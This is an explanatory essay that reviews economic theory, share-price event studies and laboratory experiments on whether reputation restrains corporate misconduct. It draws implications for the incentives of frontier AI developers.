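# Do companies protect their reputation at the expense of profit? The evidence, and what it implies for AI developers

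## When protecting a reputation pays: the economic theory

A company has a good reputation when the people who deal with it expect it to keep its promises. That expectation is worth money because customers pay more for goods they trust, workers accept jobs more readily, and lenders charge less interest. Executives often say they would give up profit to keep this trust, and economists have long tried to work out when to believe them. The same question now arises about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because a developer that delays a product to make it safer loses revenue and may let a competitor get ahead.

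A company that protects its reputation at the expense of profit may be giving up profit now to earn more later, or giving it up for good. The financial economist Jonathan Karpoff defines a firm's reputation as the present value (what future income is worth today) of the extra profit it earns because those who deal with it trust it to keep its promises. On this definition, a firm that protects its reputation is trading profit now for profit later. A carmaker that spends 60 million on a recall, and so keeps customers worth 100 million, has made an investment that an owner who cared only about profit would also make. Other firms give up profit for good, perhaps because their owners care about the people affected or feel bound by a duty. An outsider may find it hard to tell in the year of the recall which kind of firm the carmaker is. Economic theory deals mostly with the kind that seeks only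 profit.

Brand value is the part of a firm's reputation that comes from buyers recognizing and trusting its name. A counterparty is anyone who does business with the firm, such as a customer, worker, supplier, lender or investor. A third party is someone who does no business with the firm but can be harmed by its conduct, such as a family living downwind of a refinery. Short-termism means giving up larger later profits for smaller earlier ones, so it is a mistake even by the shareholders' own standard. A firm can do great harm without short-termism if the harm never costs it much.

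### How a premium keeps a firm honest

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other workmen of equal skill, and attributed this to the trust that customers had to place in them. Klein and Leffler (1981) modelled this idea in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. To isolate the effect of reputation, they assumed that no court enforces contracts and that managers care about wealth and place no value on honesty for its own sake. Buyers in the model cannot judge quality above a certain minimum before they buy, but they find out afterwards and tell one another at once, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all its future sales of the better product.

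Suppose competition has pushed the price of the good version down to what it costs to make. An honest firm then never earns anything above its costs, so it would lose no profit if its customers left. A firm that sells the shoddy version at the good version's price makes a quick gain. Every firm therefore cheats, even if every customer would hear about it afterwards. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay more than the price of the shoddy version, so the good version disappears from the market, even though people would gladly have paid what it costs to make.

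Firms have a reason to stay honest when buyers pay a premium above cost, because an honest firm collects the premium every year and a cheat collects it only once. Klein and Leffler show that a premium large enough to deter cheating exists under most plausible conditions. At a real interest rate of 5%, for instance, it exists unless a cheating firm would expand by more than 20 times its honest output. They liken the premium to "protection money" that consumers pay for good behaviour.

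Such a premium would normally attract new firms until competition eliminated it, but here the price cannot fall because buyers take a lower price as a sign that the seller means to cheat. Firms compete instead by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. Entry stops when this spending equals the present value of the premium. Klein and Leffler call the result brand-name capital and compare it to collateral that the firm forfeits if it cheats. On their account, even an advertisement with no product information is useful to buyers, because it shows that the firm has spent heavily on its name and would lose that investment by cheating.

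Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also concluded that high quality must sell above cost. The algebra is easiest to follow in the working paper, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*. A firm with a good name can "milk" it by selling shoddy goods at the high price for one period and then leaving the market, or it can carry on as before. Carrying on pays at least as well if

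price ≥ cost of good version + r × (cost of good version − cost of minimum version),

where r is the interest rate over one period. New firms, which must sell at the shoddy price until they have proved themselves, compete the price down to exactly this level. If the good version costs 80 to make, the minimum version costs 50 and r is 10%, the price is 83. The extra 3 is interest on an old investment: when the firm was new and unknown, it sold for 50 something that cost it 80.

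Buyers must pay a much larger premium for a product they can trust when its quality is hard to judge. Shapiro mentions safety features, which buyers may fail to judge even after buying the product. If buyers have a one in ten chance of noticing the true quality in each period, his formula multiplies the premium by ten, and the price in the example rises from 83 to 110. Some buyers will not pay that and will settle for the minimum quality. A stricter legal minimum lowers the premium, because a firm saves less by cheating if it may not sell the worst version. However, buyers who wanted the cheapest version can no longer get it.

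Even where reputation rewards good quality, the reward comes only after a lag. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, showed that sellers who choose their quality once and for all will therefore choose lower quality than they would if buyers could see it.

### The condition, with an example

Both models set a gain now against a loss later, and a single inequality can stand for the comparison:

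q × L ≥ G.

Here q is the chance that others discover the firm has cut corners, L is the value it loses if they do, and G is what it gains from cutting them. A firm that cares only about its own value behaves well when the inequality holds. Klein and Leffler assume that customers tell one another about bad conduct, so q is 1 in their model. Economists have tried to estimate L from share prices.

Suppose a firm's good name brings in an extra 10 million a year. At a discount rate of 10%, that income, if it continues forever, is worth 10 ÷ 0.10, or 100 million, today. The firm could save 60 million by skipping a safety test. If discovery is certain, it would lose 100 million to save 60 million, so it runs the test. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the expected loss is only 50 million, so it skips the test. The break-even chance is 60%. Delay also reduces the loss. If the truth is certain to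 come out, but only after six years, the firm keeps collecting the extra income until then, and the loss is worth about 56 million today, so it skips the test.

A manager who will leave in three years, and whose pay follows each year's profit, would skip the test even if discovery were certain. The premiums that fall within her three years are worth 9.1, 8.3 and 7.5 today, about 25 in all, which is less than the 60 gained by skipping. This is short-termism in the strict sense, since she gives up 100 of the firm's value for that gain. The firm that skipped the test at a 50% chance of discovery was not short-termist, because it valued the future correctly and its expected loss was still smaller than the gain.

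### Five conditions for reputation to restrain a firm

Reputation therefore restrains a firm only if others can see its conduct, the people it harms do business with it, it looks far enough ahead, whoever makes the decision bears the loss, and the firm could survive to pay.

Buyers also need to know which company was responsible for the conduct they see. Klein and Leffler assume that buyers can identify the maker of each product. They note that when buyers can't, a shoddy supplier drives customers away from every firm in the industry and bears only part of the loss. If ten equal firms share a loss of 100, the culprit loses only 10, so it gains from cutting quality whenever that saves it more than 10. Trust that people place in a whole industry, and that one firm can damage for all, is called a collective reputation.

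The victims must be counterparties because L is the value a firm loses when people stop buying from it, working for it or lending to it, and a third party has no business to withdraw. A factory can openly poison a river and lose nothing unless its customers or workers care about the people downstream, as some do. Noe, Rebello and Rietz (2026), in *Governance, Reputation, Crises and Recovery*, allow for this in their model by letting a product's "quality" include sustainable production, where customers value it. But reputation then protects third parties only to the extent that the firm's counterparties care about them. This matters a good deal for AI because many of the people a misused model could harm have never bought anything from its developer.

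How far ahead a firm looks depends partly on its circumstances. At a discount rate of 20%, which might describe a firm desperate for cash, the reputation in the example is worth 50 instead of 100, and the firm takes the saving of 60 even if discovery is certain. A known closing date weakens the incentive to protect a reputation even more. Klein and Leffler point out that a firm has no future sales to lose in its last period, so buyers will not trust it then. The firm therefore has nothing to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Trust can survive if nobody knows when the end will come. Growth makes a reputation more valuable. If the yearly premium of 10 is expected to grow by 5% a year, the reputation is worth 200 instead of 100 at the original discount rate. A race for a market that the winner will dominate raises G, on the other side of the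 inequality, and models of competition among AI developers cover this case directly.

A firm may bear a loss that the person who made the decision does not. The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Jean Tirole remarked in 1989, in a passage Noe and colleagues quote at the head of their paper, that nobody had yet clarified what stops individuals inside a firm from milking its reputation. Most large companies are run by professional managers who own little or none of the company. Paying them in shares helps if investors can see what they are doing, because damaging the firm's reputation then immediately lowers the share price by the full value of the lost future profits. If the conduct stays hidden for a few years, a manager can sell her shares and leave before the price falls.

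Finally, no firm can lose more than it is worth. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) makes this argument about legal liability. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes him liable for $30,000, because he loses everything either way. Shavell's larger example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets considering a nuclear plant, where an accident could cause billions in losses.

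Suppose the accident would cost $5 billion and a $20 million safety system would cut its probability by one percentage point. The system would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so it is well worth building. But the utility's owners can lose only $100 million, however bad the accident, so the system saves them an expected $1 million and the utility leaves it out. A valuable reputation does little to close the gap, because it only adds to what the owners can lose. If the utility's reputation is worth another $200 million, the system saves them $3 million, still far less than it costs.

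In Shavell's model, a firm whose assets are smaller than the harm it could cause may still take proper care, depending on the legal rule. Under strict liability, where a firm must pay for any harm it causes, care rises with the firm's assets and is too low when they are small. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care. It may then take proper care even with assets somewhat below the possible harm, because doing so frees it from liability. Something similar might hold for reputation if the public could tell whether an accident was due to bad luck or carelessness, but that would be hard after a disaster.

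Firms with few assets are also reluctant to insure themselves. If the man with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would go on losses that his victims would otherwise have borne. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines laws that require firms to hold a minimum level of assets or buy insurance. These laws may improve decisions about whether to take up a risky activity and how carefully to carry it out, but they can also shut out poorer firms that ought to be allowed in. Compulsory insurance also weakens the incentive to take care when insurers cannot observe how careful their clients are.

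### Hiding bad news

So far the firm could avoid a scandal only by behaving well. It could also try to change q directly. Hauser (2023), in *Censorship and Reputation*, models a firm that can do either. Its product is either good or bad at any time, and spending on quality makes a good product more likely in future. Bad news arrives at random, but only while the product is bad, and the firm can pay to hide it from buyers. Buyers observe neither the spending on quality nor the hiding, but they know the firm can hide bad news.

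In this model, the advantage of having a good product can never exceed the cost of hiding the faults of a bad one. If hiding faults is cheaper than investing in a good product, the firm never invests. Buyers work this out, so the absence of bad news no longer reassures them. A patient firm then earns close to the lowest possible profit.

If hiding bad news is somewhat more expensive, the result is very different. Continually suppressing it costs more than making a decent product, and there are equilibria (outcomes in which everyone's expectations about the others prove correct) where quality stays high in the long run. Occasional cover-ups even help, because they keep a young firm from losing its reputation over an early failure. If hiding is impossible, the outcome depends on luck. Some firms build a lasting reputation, while others suffer bad news early and their reputations fall so far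 that rebuilding is no longer worth the cost.

Hauser's examples of cheap concealment are the Sugar Research Foundation, which paid three scientists $50,000 to play down a link between sugar and heart disease, and tobacco companies, which knew of the hazards of cigarettes as early as 1963 and hid the research. Both industries hid the harm instead of removing it, as Hauser predicts. But he also predicts that cheap concealment will ruin a firm's profits because buyers will become suspicious when it stays silent, and smokers went on buying cigarettes for decades. Where buyers are less suspicious than Hauser assumes, hiding bad news is more profitable than his model implies. His advice to regulators still holds, because raising the cost of concealment can improve conduct even if some concealment continues.

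### Repairing a reputation

A firm that expects to recover from a scandal has less reason to avoid one. The firm in the earlier example has a reputation worth 100. If, after discovery, it could spend 10 on a reform (new managers, new controls, an independent committee) with a 60% chance of fully restoring that reputation, the attempt would be worth 60 − 10, or 50. Discovery would then cost the firm 50 instead of 100, so it would take the saving of 60 even if it were sure of being found out.

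Noe and colleagues build a full model of this effect. It is easiest to follow in an earlier version, Noe, Rebello and Rietz (2020), also titled *Governance, Reputation, Crises and Recovery*, in which a firm sells one product in each of two periods. Buyers value a good product at 1 and a bad one at 0. Whoever runs the firm can secretly cut costs if its internal controls are weak, and outsiders do not know whether they are. Suppose buyers think there is a 50% chance that the controls are sound, and a product made with these cost cuts is still good 60% of the time. Buyers will then pay 0.8 to a firm that they expect to cheat whenever it can. One bad product proves that the controls are weak, and the price of the next product falls to 0.6 unless the firm reforms. A successful reform restores the price, but this also shrinks the penalty meant to keep the firm honest.

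Professional management softens the effect, which is surprising after the example of the manager with three years to go. In the model, however, owners can tie a manager's pay to good conduct, and they dismiss her if a bad product exposes her. The firm may recover afterwards, but she won't share in the gains as an owner who runs the firm himself would, so the prospect of reform doesn't reduce her punishment. Owners still have to find the incentive pay worth its cost, and they are less likely to do so when buyers already trust the firm.

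Companies have had very mixed success in repairing their reputations. Among the cases that Noe and colleagues list, Mattel recalled toys with lead paint in 2007, changed suppliers and put its own staff in their factories. By 2024 it ranked 25th in a survey of the reputations of 100 highly visible brands in America. Takata, which had manipulated test data on its airbag inflators, went bankrupt in 2017. Companies do not adopt their form of management at random, so such cases cannot isolate the effect of a second chance. The three economists therefore tested their model in a laboratory, with students playing the firms and their customers. The option to reform made cheating more common, and owner-managed firms cheated significantly more than professionally managed ones in the settings where the model predicted they would. The players' behaviour departed from the exact predictions, and they adjusted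 with experience instead of reasoning ahead as the theory assumes, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

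## How share prices react when misconduct becomes public

Reputation restrains a firm only if losing it costs more than cutting corners saves, and theory alone cannot establish how large that loss is. Most of the evidence comes from share prices, which depend on investors' expectations of a company's future earnings. If a scandal is going to drive away customers or make lenders charge more, the share price should fall as soon as the news arrives, long before the effects appear in the company's accounts.

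### Measuring a reputational loss

An event study measures how far a share price moves on a piece of news beyond what the whole market's movement predicts. The researcher estimates how the share usually moves with the market, often from about a year of daily prices ending just before the news. The abnormal return, the part of the movement that the study attributes to the news, is then

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return),

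where α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly it responds to the market. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market falls by 1% on the day a newspaper reports a fraud, the formula predicts a fall of 1.2% in the share. If the share falls by 6%, the abnormal return is −4.8%. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $480 million. One firm's price may have moved for some unrelated reason that day, so researchers average over many firms.

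Only part of the $480 million is a loss of reputation. The company may also have to pay fines, settle lawsuits and repair the damage. If it lied in its accounts, its shares were overpriced, and they would have fallen when the truth came out even if everyone trusted the company as much as before. The reputational loss is what remains after the researcher subtracts all of these.

In a 2012 survey of this research, Karpoff works through the case of the copier maker Xerox, which had overstated its earnings. The affair cut the company's market value by about $5 billion. Karpoff attributes $1.139 billion of this to the correction of the inflated accounts and $0.523 billion to legal penalties, which leaves a reputational loss of about $3.33 billion. (This breakdown comes from a figure in the survey, whose text gives slightly different numbers.) The legal penalties were about a tenth of the total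 loss to Xerox's shareholders.

### Accounting fraud

The split for Xerox is close to the average for companies that US authorities have caught falsifying their accounts. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 enforcement actions for this offence that the Securities and Exchange Commission (the US financial regulator) and the Department of Justice began between 1978 and 2002.

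News of such a case usually comes out in stages. First the company admits to an irregularity, or its auditor resigns. Later the company discloses an investigation, the regulator brings charges, and shareholders sue. The announcement that set off the investigation cut the share price by an average of 25% in one day. Platinum Software's shares fell by 64% when it announced that four top officers were leaving and that it would have to correct its published results. Because each stage brought further losses, the three economists added up the abnormal returns over all the announcements in a case. For the 384 firms with enough data, these added up to an average loss of 38%.

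To estimate how much of this was a correction, they took each firm's largest write-off in any one year after the fraud and converted it to a market value. If a firm claims $10 million of assets that it doesn't have, and investors in its industry typically pay $1.50 for each dollar of assets on the books, the lie has added $15 million to its value. Many write-offs have nothing to do with fraud, so this method probably overstates the correction and understates the reputational loss.

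The correction accounted for 24.5% of the total loss, fines and settlements for 8.8%, and lost reputation for the remaining 66.6%, about 7.5 times the legal penalties. For each dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out and another $3.08, of which $2.71 was lost reputation. Regulators had fined only 47 of the 585 firms, and the median fine was less than $1 million, so someone looking only at fines would have concluded that false accounting went almost unpunished.

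These percentages describe the total dollars lost, and a few very large cases account for much of that total. The average loss was $397 million, while the median was $21 million. Of the 384 firms, 78 had no reputational loss, because the correction and the legal penalties were enough to explain the whole fall in value.

### Customers, investors and strangers

Adding up share-price reactions to several announcements over several years is imprecise, because news can leak between announcements and investors have to guess the eventual fine. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) used a cleaner test in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*. They studied a period when the UK's financial regulators normally kept an investigation secret until they had finished it, then announced the offence, the fine and any compensation on a single day. Shareholders in the UK almost never sue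 over such misconduct, so investors had little reason to worry about later lawsuits.

Of 341 enforcement notices published between January 2001 and January 2011, the study used 40 that concerned listed companies and had neither leaked nor coincided with other news. The average abnormal return over the three days around the notice was −1.68%. Fines equaled 0.15% of the firm's value and compensation 0.12%, which leaves a reputational loss of 1.41%, roughly nine times the fines, or five times the fines and compensation together.

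The average combines two groups of cases with very different results. In 26 cases the firm had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable mortgage products or by delaying bad news that investors were entitled to know. These firms' shares fell by 2.62% on average. In the other 14 the firm had harmed third parties, for example by failing to check its clients for money laundering or by trading to move a market price. These firms' shares rose by 0.24% on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The size of the fines cannot explain the difference, because fines were slightly larger in the cases that harmed third parties.

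Forty cases is a small sample, and the size of the effect depends on which cases are included. When Armour and colleagues added back most of the cases they had excluded, bringing the total to 80, the average fall shrank to 0.92% and was statistically significant on only one of their two tests. In this larger sample, share prices still fell by 1.32% on average when the misconduct harmed customers or investors, but rose by 0.12% when it harmed third parties.

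Pollution, which mostly harms third parties, provides a much larger test. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that violations reduced the responsible firms' value, but by amounts similar to the legal penalties. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and the first press report of an allegation cut the firm's share price by 1.69% on average. In the cases with data on penalties, however, fines and clean-up costs averaged 2.26% of the firm's market value, while the share price fell by only 0.62%, so the penalties were large enough to explain the whole loss.

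When cases that first reached the press at settlement were excluded, lost reputation made up about a fifth of the fall in value, an amount statistically indistinguishable from zero. The loss rose with the size of the eventual fine or damage award but was unrelated to the type of harm. Investors apparently tried to forecast the legal penalty and paid little attention to the harm done to people nearby.

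Two other studies reached similar conclusions about environmental harm. The first, by Jones and Rubin in 2001, is cited by De Batz and Kočenda (2023), in *Financial Crime and Punishment*, among the research in which share prices reacted weakly or not at all. In the second, *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the 2005 analysis on the original data, confirmed it, and then applied the same method to more recent violations. Share prices fell by less than before, and the average reputational penalty was still insignificant, even though the spread of sustainable investing and social media after 2000 might have been expected to increase it.

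This divide between counterparties and third parties, which theory predicts, is the most important pattern in the literature because it shows which harms the market punishes. Fraud against a firm's own customers or investors can cost it several times any fine. According to Mirova's summary, earlier work by some of the same economists attributed over 90% of the total penalty for fraud to lost reputation. Pollution, by contrast, costs the firm little more than the law makes it pay. In an earlier working paper, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999) concluded that legal penalties, not reputation, deter pollution. They also found those penalties highly unpredictable, which makes them a poor substitute for reputational losses.

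A company that can harm both groups therefore has a stronger financial incentive to avoid harming the people it does business with than to avoid harming strangers. If an AI developer leaked its customers' confidential files, this research suggests that it would lose a lot of business. If someone used its model to defraud people who had never heard of the company, the research gives little reason to expect a loss beyond whatever a court imposed, unless the news also made customers doubt the product. This difference is an average, however, and the same act can harm both groups. Volkswagen's use of software to cheat emissions tests, which US regulators exposed in 2015, polluted the air for everyone and deceived people who had bought the cars.

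Armour and colleagues point out that investors in the British cases who had feared something worse may have been relieved to learn that an offence harmed only outsiders. The small price reaction would then partly reflect what investors already suspected, and the true cost to the firm could be somewhat larger than that reaction. This could hardly explain the results for pollution, where investors often learned of the problem from the first press report and the price fell, but by no more than the expected penalties.

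### Recalls, crashes and bribes

Faulty products harm customers, so the pattern predicts a reputational loss when a carmaker recalls a model or an airliner crashes. Karpoff, Lee and Martin cite Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) as finding such losses after recalls, and Mitchell and Maloney (1989) as finding them after air disasters. Mitchell and Maloney found that an airline's shares fell significantly after a crash only when the airline was to blame. We would expect this if passengers were revising their opinion of the airline and not just growing afraid of flying.

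Recalls and crashes lead to smaller losses than false accounts do, according to de Batz and Kočenda's review of the literature. One likely reason is that a recall concerns a single product, whereas false accounts give lenders, suppliers and shareholders reason to doubt everything else the company has told them. A recall may also reassure customers that the company deals with faults when it finds them. This is worrying for safety, since a fault that kills people may damage a firm's reputation less than a false balance sheet does.

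Researchers disagree about how much bribery damages a company's reputation. The victims of a bribe paid to a foreign official are mostly third parties, such as the rival firms that lost the contract and the citizens whose government overpaid, so the reputational loss should be small. De Batz and Kočenda cite Karpoff's reviews of the evidence for the view that foreign bribery, like pollution, is an exception to the usual heavy reputational penalty. *Corporate Reputation's Invisible Hand* (Sampath, Gardberg and Rahman, 2018) examined bribery investigations between 1978 and 2010 and reached the opposite conclusion. The companies under investigation lost $60.61 billion in market value, and the paper attributed 81.8% of that loss to reputation.

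The two findings may be compatible, because a company that pays bribes usually has to disguise them in its books. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, the US law against bribing foreign officials, also introduced the rules on accurate records that Karpoff, Lee and Martin used to find the accounting frauds they studied. A bribery case may therefore also involve deceiving investors, who are counterparties. Sampath and colleagues' other results fit this explanation reasonably well. Firms lost more when their own executives were involved, which would give investors reason to distrust the management, and when they had paid the bribes in less corrupt countries, where bribery is harder to excuse as local custom. Settling the matter would require comparing bribery cases that involved false accounts with cases that did not.

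### Whether the losses are real

A fall in the share price reflects only what investors forecast, and they might be panicking at bad news. If so, the price should recover once they calm down. For ten days after the announcement, Armour and colleagues tracked the shares of firms that had harmed customers or investors, and they saw no recovery. Ten days is too short to rule out a slower recovery, so it helps to look at what customers, lenders and boards did afterwards.

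Alexander (1999) studied companies that had committed federal crimes and reported that some customers ended their contracts and that managers lost their jobs. Murphy, Shrieves and Tibbs (2009) looked at later financial results and, according to Karpoff, Lee and Martin, found that reputational losses went together with lower earnings and a higher cost of raising money. Karpoff's definition of lost reputation includes both.

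The losses from false accounting also varied between firms roughly as theory predicts. Klein and Leffler's model implies that reputation matters most where buyers cannot write everything they care about into a contract. Firms that spent money on research, or whose assets were largely intangible, lost a larger share of their value through damage to their reputations, though the statistical evidence is fairly weak. Firms with heavy debts also lost more, probably because they depended on lenders who now had reason to doubt their figures.

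Some of what researchers count as reputational loss has other causes. Karpoff, Lee and Martin include the time managers spend on the investigation and the cost of new internal controls, which the firm would bear even if every customer remained loyal.

### How far to trust the estimates

Researchers estimate the reputational loss by subtracting other costs from the fall in a company's value, so any cost they leave out is counted as reputational loss. Karpoff, Lee and Martin had no figures for legal defence costs, so they tested what would happen if these equalled all the fines and settlements combined. Reputation would still account for more than half of the fall in value. Even if they had underestimated the correction for false accounts by a third, the reputational loss would still be more than five times the legal penalties.

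The loss of profits from the misconduct itself is harder to rule out as an explanation. A bank that has to stop selling unsuitable mortgages loses the income from those sales, so its shares would fall even if its customers never heard about the misconduct. To test this explanation, Armour and colleagues compared offences that had plainly raised profits with others that had not, such as failing to protect customers' data. Share prices did not fall further after the plainly profitable offences, which suggests that lost income was not the explanation. But the test compared only 26 cases, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

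False accounts raise a similar problem, because companies often falsify their figures to hide that they are failing. When the fraud comes out, investors learn that the business is worse than they thought, which can reduce its value by more than the correction of past figures accounts for. About half of the 384 firms collapsed or left the stock exchange while their cases were under way. Karpoff, Lee and Martin therefore repeated the calculation for the 194 that survived and found that an even larger share of the loss, 73%, remained to be explained by reputation. This only partly answers the objection, because a firm can survive and still have much poorer prospects than its false accounts led investors to expect.

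A more serious doubt is whether the published results are representative. De Batz and Kočenda combined 480 estimates from 111 event studies of financial crimes by listed companies, covering about 32,500 cases in 17 countries. The published estimates implied an average abnormal return of −1.8% for each day studied, but large negative results had apparently been much more likely to appear in journals than small or positive ones. After correcting for this, they estimated an average of −0.5% a day, less than a third of the published figure. Over the whole period around the news, the correction reduced the average fall from 4.8% to 2.1%.

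Such a correction shrinks estimates of reputational loss proportionally more than estimates of the fall in share price, because researchers calculate the reputational loss by subtracting fines and other direct costs from the fall. Suppose those costs take 1% of a firm's value. A 4.8% fall then implies a reputational loss of 3.8%, and a 2.1% fall implies a loss of 1.1%. The correction cuts the fall by a little over half but the reputational loss by about 70%. De Batz and Kočenda's correction applies to the average of the literature, not to any particular study, and their analysis still found unusually strong reactions to accounting frauds and crimes in the United States. The largest American estimates could therefore be accurate for the cases they cover but misleading about what misconduct usually costs.

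Estimates of reputational loss also depend on which cases a study includes. Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2017) examined a large and varied sample of corporate lawsuits and found smaller reputational losses than earlier researchers had. Armour and colleagues suggest that this sample included less serious suits, in which no regulator had intervened and shareholders had not brought a class action. That seems likely, but it also means managers can learn less from the famous multiples, which measure losses after a regulator has exposed a serious fraud. Most corporate trouble does not lead to that kind of exposure.

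### Whether fraud pays

Every event study leaves out the firms that nobody caught, and a manager who is considering fraud will care about her chance of being one of them. Karpoff, Lee and Martin's figures give a rough idea of how high the chance of detection must be for fraud to lose money. Suppose a firm inflates its value by $1 and keeps that dollar if nobody finds out. If someone does find out, it loses the dollar again and a further $3.08. With a chance p of detection, the expected gain is

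(1 − p) × $1 − p × $3.08 = $1 − p × $4.08.

The gain is zero when p is 1/4.08, or about 25%. Below that, fraud pays on average, even with the full reputational penalty.

Estimates of the actual chance of being caught range from 3.5% to 40%. Karpoff, Lee and Martin arrived at 40% by comparing the number of enforcement actions with the number of firms that had corrected their published accounts. They call this very rough, and it is probably too high, because it leaves out firms that falsify their accounts and never correct them. To account for undetected fraud, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. These companies came under much closer scrutiny than others, and by comparing how much fraud came to light in the two groups, the study estimated that only about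 a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. Alawadhi and colleagues (2020), cited by de Batz and Kočenda, estimated that US authorities eventually catch and punish 3.5% of false accounting. Part of the gap between the last two estimates arises because a fraud can become public without leading to any official sanction.

The table applies the formula to these three estimates. The last column shows the result if the reputational part of the penalty is only a third as large, in line with de Batz and Kočenda's correction. The smaller penalty raises the break-even chance from 25% to 44%.

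| Chance of detection | Expected gain per $1 of inflation | Expected gain if the reputational loss is a third as large |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | +$0.86 | +$0.92 |
| 33% | −$0.36 | +$0.25 |
| 40% | −$0.64 | +$0.09 |

With the original penalty, fraud loses money if a third of cases are detected and is very profitable if only one in thirty is. With the smaller penalty, it is profitable at all three detection rates. The answer therefore depends on the size of the penalty and the detection rate, and nobody has measured either well. The calculation assumes that firms that escape detection would have lost as much as those that were caught. If the frauds that come to light are mostly the largest and clumsiest, a typical hidden fraud would cost its firm less if discovered, and the detection rate at which fraud breaks even would be higher still.

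A firm as a whole cannot really keep the inflated dollar, since its false profits never turn into cash. The gain goes to shareholders and managers who sell while the price is too high. An executive can therefore benefit from committing fraud even if the company can expect to lose from it, unless she is also punished personally. Some executives are punished. The 585 enforcement actions named 2,381 individuals, and Karpoff, Lee and Martin found in a companion paper that the penalties for managers were also substantial.

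## Experiments on whether buyers, workers and sellers pay for good conduct

When a company harms strangers, its share price falls by little more than the penalties investors expect it to pay. This may be because its customers and workers don't care about the victims, or because they care but don't know about the harm or have no better company to turn to. An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by telling people about the harm, offering them a better alternative, and watching what they choose. Because the experimenter decides at random who faces which choice, any consistent difference in behaviour must come from the choice and not from the kind of person who faced it.

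### Mice and money

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech let people choose between receiving money and saving a mouse's life. They used real mice left over from animal research, which laboratories would otherwise have killed. The experimenters bought and looked after every mouse that a participant saved. Before choosing, participants watched a video of mice dying from poison gas.

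In an experiment by Falk and Szech, some participants chose alone between taking €10 and saving a mouse's life. Others bargained in pairs, as a seller and a buyer, over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed on a split. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, report that 46.0% (57 of 124) of the people who decided alone took the €10, while 72.2% (26 of 36) of the sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets lower people's moral standards.

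They also ran a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers (Legal Planet, *On our reading list*, 2013). Falk argued that people in such a market can tell themselves, "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will" (University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values*, 2013). The excuse is partly true in this market, since if one seller refuses, one of the other eight may make the trade instead. Executives at an AI company can say the same about a risky model if they expect a competitor to release a similar one.

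### Markets or repetition

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir doubted that the market was responsible. People who decided alone chose once, while the bargaining pairs played ten rounds, and Falk and Szech used the lowest price each seller would accept in any round. A seller who demanded more than €10 in nine rounds but accepted €10 in the tenth therefore counted as willing to kill the mouse for €10.

To separate the two influences, the three economists ran an experiment in Zurich in which they independently varied whether participants traded in a market and how many rounds they played. Participants could divide 20 Swiss francs, but if they took the money, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs (about $65) for surgery on a leprosy patient in India. Some participants bargained over the money in pairs. Others decided alone which divisions between themselves and a passive partner they would accept.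 In both groups, some participants did this once and others ten times. The economists also asked 62 other people how most of their group would judge someone who took the money, and 61 expected disapproval, so the choice was a moral one.

The table gives the share of participants who would give up the patient's surgery for 10 francs or less.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
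| Bargaining in pairs | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The top left and bottom right figures reproduce Falk and Szech's result almost exactly. But bargaining made no significant difference when the number of rounds was the same, and repetition raised the share by about 30 percentage points.

Some of that rise comes from counting each person's lowest price, because ten rounds give a participant ten chances to name a low one. When Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir used each person's median price instead, the ten-round shares fell to about 57% with or without bargaining, which was still significantly higher than after one round. Of the 98 people who decided alone ten times, 41 named the same price every time, and they behaved just like people who had chosen once. Among the other 57, 42.1% would have taken 10 francs or less in their most generous round, and 89.5% in their least generous. One possible explanation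 is moral licensing, in which a good deed makes people feel entitled to a bad one, but the economists did not design the experiment to test it.

This is not very reassuring about companies, which face the same temptation with every product they launch. People who chose repeatedly were much more likely to make at least one bad choice, and when a single lapse can do serious harm, a company's worst decision matters more than its typical one.

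Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir tested bargaining between two people, either of whom could secure the donation by refusing to deal. Their results therefore leave open whether people behave worse in a large market, where someone else may make the deal if they refuse. The researchers do not claim that markets never erode moral behaviour.

### Paying more to avoid harm

Most customers choose between products, and the more harmful one may be cheaper. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, reproduced this choice in a laboratory market. Sellers could make a product cheaply in a way that hurt a third party, or spend more to reduce the harm. In Switzerland, many sellers chose the more expensive method, and many buyers paid extra for the less harmful product. An earlier version of the paper, by Bartling and Weber (2013), reported that this behaviour generally persisted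 when sellers faced stronger competition and when buyers had limited information.

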